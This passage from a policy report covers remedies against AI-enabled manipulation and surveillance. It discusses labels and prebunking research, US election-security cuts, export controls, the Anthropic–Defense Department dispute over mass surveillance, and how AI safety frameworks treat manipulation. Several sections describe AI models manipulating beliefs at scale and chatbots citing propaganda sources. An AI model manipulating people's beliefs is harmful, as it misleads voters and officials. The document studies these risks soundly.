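In December 2025, X received the first fine under the law, €120 million, for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers. None of these breaches concerned what X's algorithm recommends. The barriers to researchers may still matter most for ranking vulnerabilities, because better access would let researchers measure effects they can now only guess at.

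The law also requires large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The X experiment suggests that this option does little for people an algorithm has already influenced. A non-profiled feed might protect new users better if it were the default.

Where no such law exists, people depend on what platforms do voluntarily. Bentzen gives the example of Iraq, which had no rules on AI-generated content before its November 2025 election. In June 2025, Facebook's oversight board had criticised the platform for failing to label and remove a fake recording in which Kurdish politicians appeared to discuss rigging a vote.

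### Labels and prior warnings

Warning labels on false claims work to some extent. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, found that such labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28% and sharing by about 25%. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who trusted fact-checkers least.

Labels that only say "AI-generated" are much cruder. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. The label lowered people's accuracy ratings for both true and false headlines, by about a third as much as a "false" label did. A rule requiring labels on everything made with AI would therefore also reduce honest publishers' credibility somewhat.

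Labeling an argument as AI-written may also fail to make it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. The messages changed people's views about as much when the label named an AI as when it named a human expert. This fits the earlier election experiments, whose participants knew an AI would try to persuade them.

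Warning people about manipulation in advance, known as "prebunking", doesn't require catching each falsehood. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos explaining common tricks such as scapegoating and emotionally loaded language. When they ran the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers became about 5% better at recognising the tricks. The gain is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. The researchers tested recognition within a day, so the result doesn't show that viewers resisted real propaganda weeks later.

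None of these methods protects people much in the first hours after a fake appears. For example, fact-checkers investigating the Talarico video needed time to find the real person whose identity it had used. Labels depend on the platform's cooperation, so they do little when its owner wants people to believe the claim.

AI companies can reduce the damage by choosing more carefully which pages their chatbots search. The audits give some indirect evidence that this works. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, Copilot cited Pravda at a much higher rate than the other chatbots, which suggests that a company's choices matter and that the weaker products could improve. A better test would be to ask one product the same questions before and after a change to its filters, but outsiders can do this only if the company announces the change.

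### US election warnings before the midterms

Officials can warn voters about a foreign operation only if somebody detects it and somebody else passes the warning on. The United States built a system for this after 2016, much of it during Trump's first term, and his second administration dismantled a large part of it.

During the 2024 election, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a war room that shared intelligence with state and local officials and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency was due to be largely absent on election day in 2026. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that CISA had lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its staff. The administration also scaled back the intelligence centre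 that tracked foreign influence. The Brennan Center says the FBI closed a task force that shared information with states and social media companies.

Republicans who supported scaling back the centre argued that its work against foreign disinformation had suppressed conservatives' speech. Their argument is a version of Kulveit and colleagues' worry that a state protecting people from harmful content gains power over what they hear.

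The damage was greatest between detection and warning. Intelligence agencies were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations, but the channels for telling election officials were "at their weakest since the 2016 vote", according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Senator Mark Warner asked how a finding would now reach local officials at all.

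Some cooperation continued. The office of the director of national intelligence said its briefings matched those of earlier election years, and the FBI and CISA issued a joint public warning about AI-powered attacks in October, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026). CISA also renewed some of its support for states, but some officials told DiMolfetta that it had come too late (*Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*, 2026).

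Restoring trust will be harder than replacing staff. Landers and Adams of PBS describe a call between CISA and state officials 85 days before the vote. One state official asked why they should trust an agency whose boss had threatened to prosecute them, and another compared the briefing to security theatre. A government warning about foreign lies works only if people believe the government, so a ruler who loses or abuses that trust also weakens the information ecosystem.

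Some of these cuts don't affect defences against manipulation, because much of the help CISA used to provide was for protecting voting equipment and databases from hackers.

### Export controls on surveillance tools

Democracies can try to keep surveillance technology away from governments that would abuse it. EU exporters need a licence for listed surveillance products, and national authorities can require one for other products that a buyer may use for repression. In 2019, citing repression in Xinjiang, the United States put the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and several facial-recognition companies on a trade blacklist, which limited what American firms could sell them.

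Export controls work best when few countries make a product, but a government that can't buy facial recognition from Europe or the United States can often buy it from China, the largest exporter in Beraja and colleagues' data. The blacklist restricts Chinese companies' access to American parts, which may make their products worse or more expensive, but it doesn't restrict their sales to third countries.

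Autocracies and weak democracies tend to buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. A more promising approach would therefore be for licensing authorities elsewhere to treat unrest as a reason to examine new orders and cancel support contracts. This would help only where the buyer depends on suppliers in democracies, and nobody has tested how often buyers do.

Language models make the problem harder. A single consultant built Mali's platform with Claude's help, so customs officers had no shipment to stop. Controls on cameras or phone-interception equipment would also not cover software that only combines records the state already has.

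### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested whether an AI company can restrain a democratic government's surveillance. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors.

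Officials said mass surveillance was already illegal and they had no plans for it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses a lawful product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the law had not kept up. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

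This argument combines three of the candidate vulnerabilities: the data is already for sale, AI turns it into surveillance capacity, and the government has the power to use the result. The bulk-data rule does not help, because it restricts sales to China and Russia but not to American agencies. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required agencies to get a court order before acquiring many such records, but the Senate never voted on it.

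The dispute also shows that a company's rules are a limited check on government. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department, and said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. A government can generally look for a supplier with fewer conditions, or use its buying power to punish the one that refuses. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Courts can protect a company from retaliation, but that protection doesn't oblige other companies to refuse.

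### Checks on owners

The European Media Freedom Act, which Bentzen also lists, is one of the few remedies that deal directly with the owner of a news channel. It requires news outlets to disclose who owns them and governments to disclose how much advertising they buy. It also protects the independence of public broadcasters and requires national authorities to assess how a large media merger would affect the range of views available.

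These rules would apply to the earlier invented example, in which a friend of the president buys the country's most trusted broadcaster. An independent regulator might block the sale or attach conditions. But if the president has filled the regulator with allies, its assessment may be a formality. Hungary, whose government under Viktor Orbán had brought much of the press under friendly control, challenged the law at the EU's top court. Most of the law has applied only since August 2025, so it is too early to judge its effect on manipulation.

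Audits have a similar weakness. They can detect an owner's slant but can't make the owner change it, and where a state allows only approved chatbots and broadcasters, users can't switch to another. Audits therefore work best in countries that still have real competition, as well as courts and regulators the owner can't control.

### How AI safety rules treat manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban also covers systems that exploit weaknesses caused by age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Companies that break it can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover.

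Enforcing the ban against an influence operation would be difficult. The ban covers only techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made, or that are intended to do so. Investigators almost never know how people would have voted without an operation. Foreign intelligence services are also unlikely to pay European fines, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

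The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, calls for earlier action, before anyone has misused the model. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers, including through personalised targeting. This covers both voters and individual officials, but signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

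Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would likely result. The company's experiments on harmful manipulation are part of its work to measure this ability.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Its 2023 framework had tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons, and the company had rated GPT-4o a medium risk in this category. Under the new criteria, a tracked risk must be measurable and severe, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would address it through its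 rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

The misuse records suggest that a campaign's success depends more on access to an audience than on how persuasive the model is, so investigating users may achieve more than testing models. But investigators can't follow banned users to other models, while testing before release could help the company decide what to release. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible also excludes a slow loss of trust almost by definition.

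| Rule | Personal data | Surveillance capacity | Power structures | Information ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans exploiting certain personal weaknesses | Bans some uses of facial recognition, with exceptions for police and national security | Very little | Bans harmful manipulation and requires disclosure of deepfakes |
| EU code of practice | Includes personalised targeting | Not a named risk | Not a named risk | Includes manipulation of large populations |
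| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | Only if a profile makes the model more manipulative | Not covered | Not covered | Covers large changes in belief in high-stakes situations |
| OpenAI's framework from April 2025 | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked; the company relies on usage rules and investigations |

Apart from parts of the AI Act, these rules treat manipulation mainly as something a model does to the person who talks to it or reads its output. They don't address a developer who slants its own chatbot to please a government, or a president's friend who buys a television station. They also barely cover clerical tasks such as sorting stolen messages or compiling dossiers, which is how several operators in Anthropic's records used personal data. In practice, none of the four can constrain a security service that runs an open model on its own computers, as Mali's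 does.
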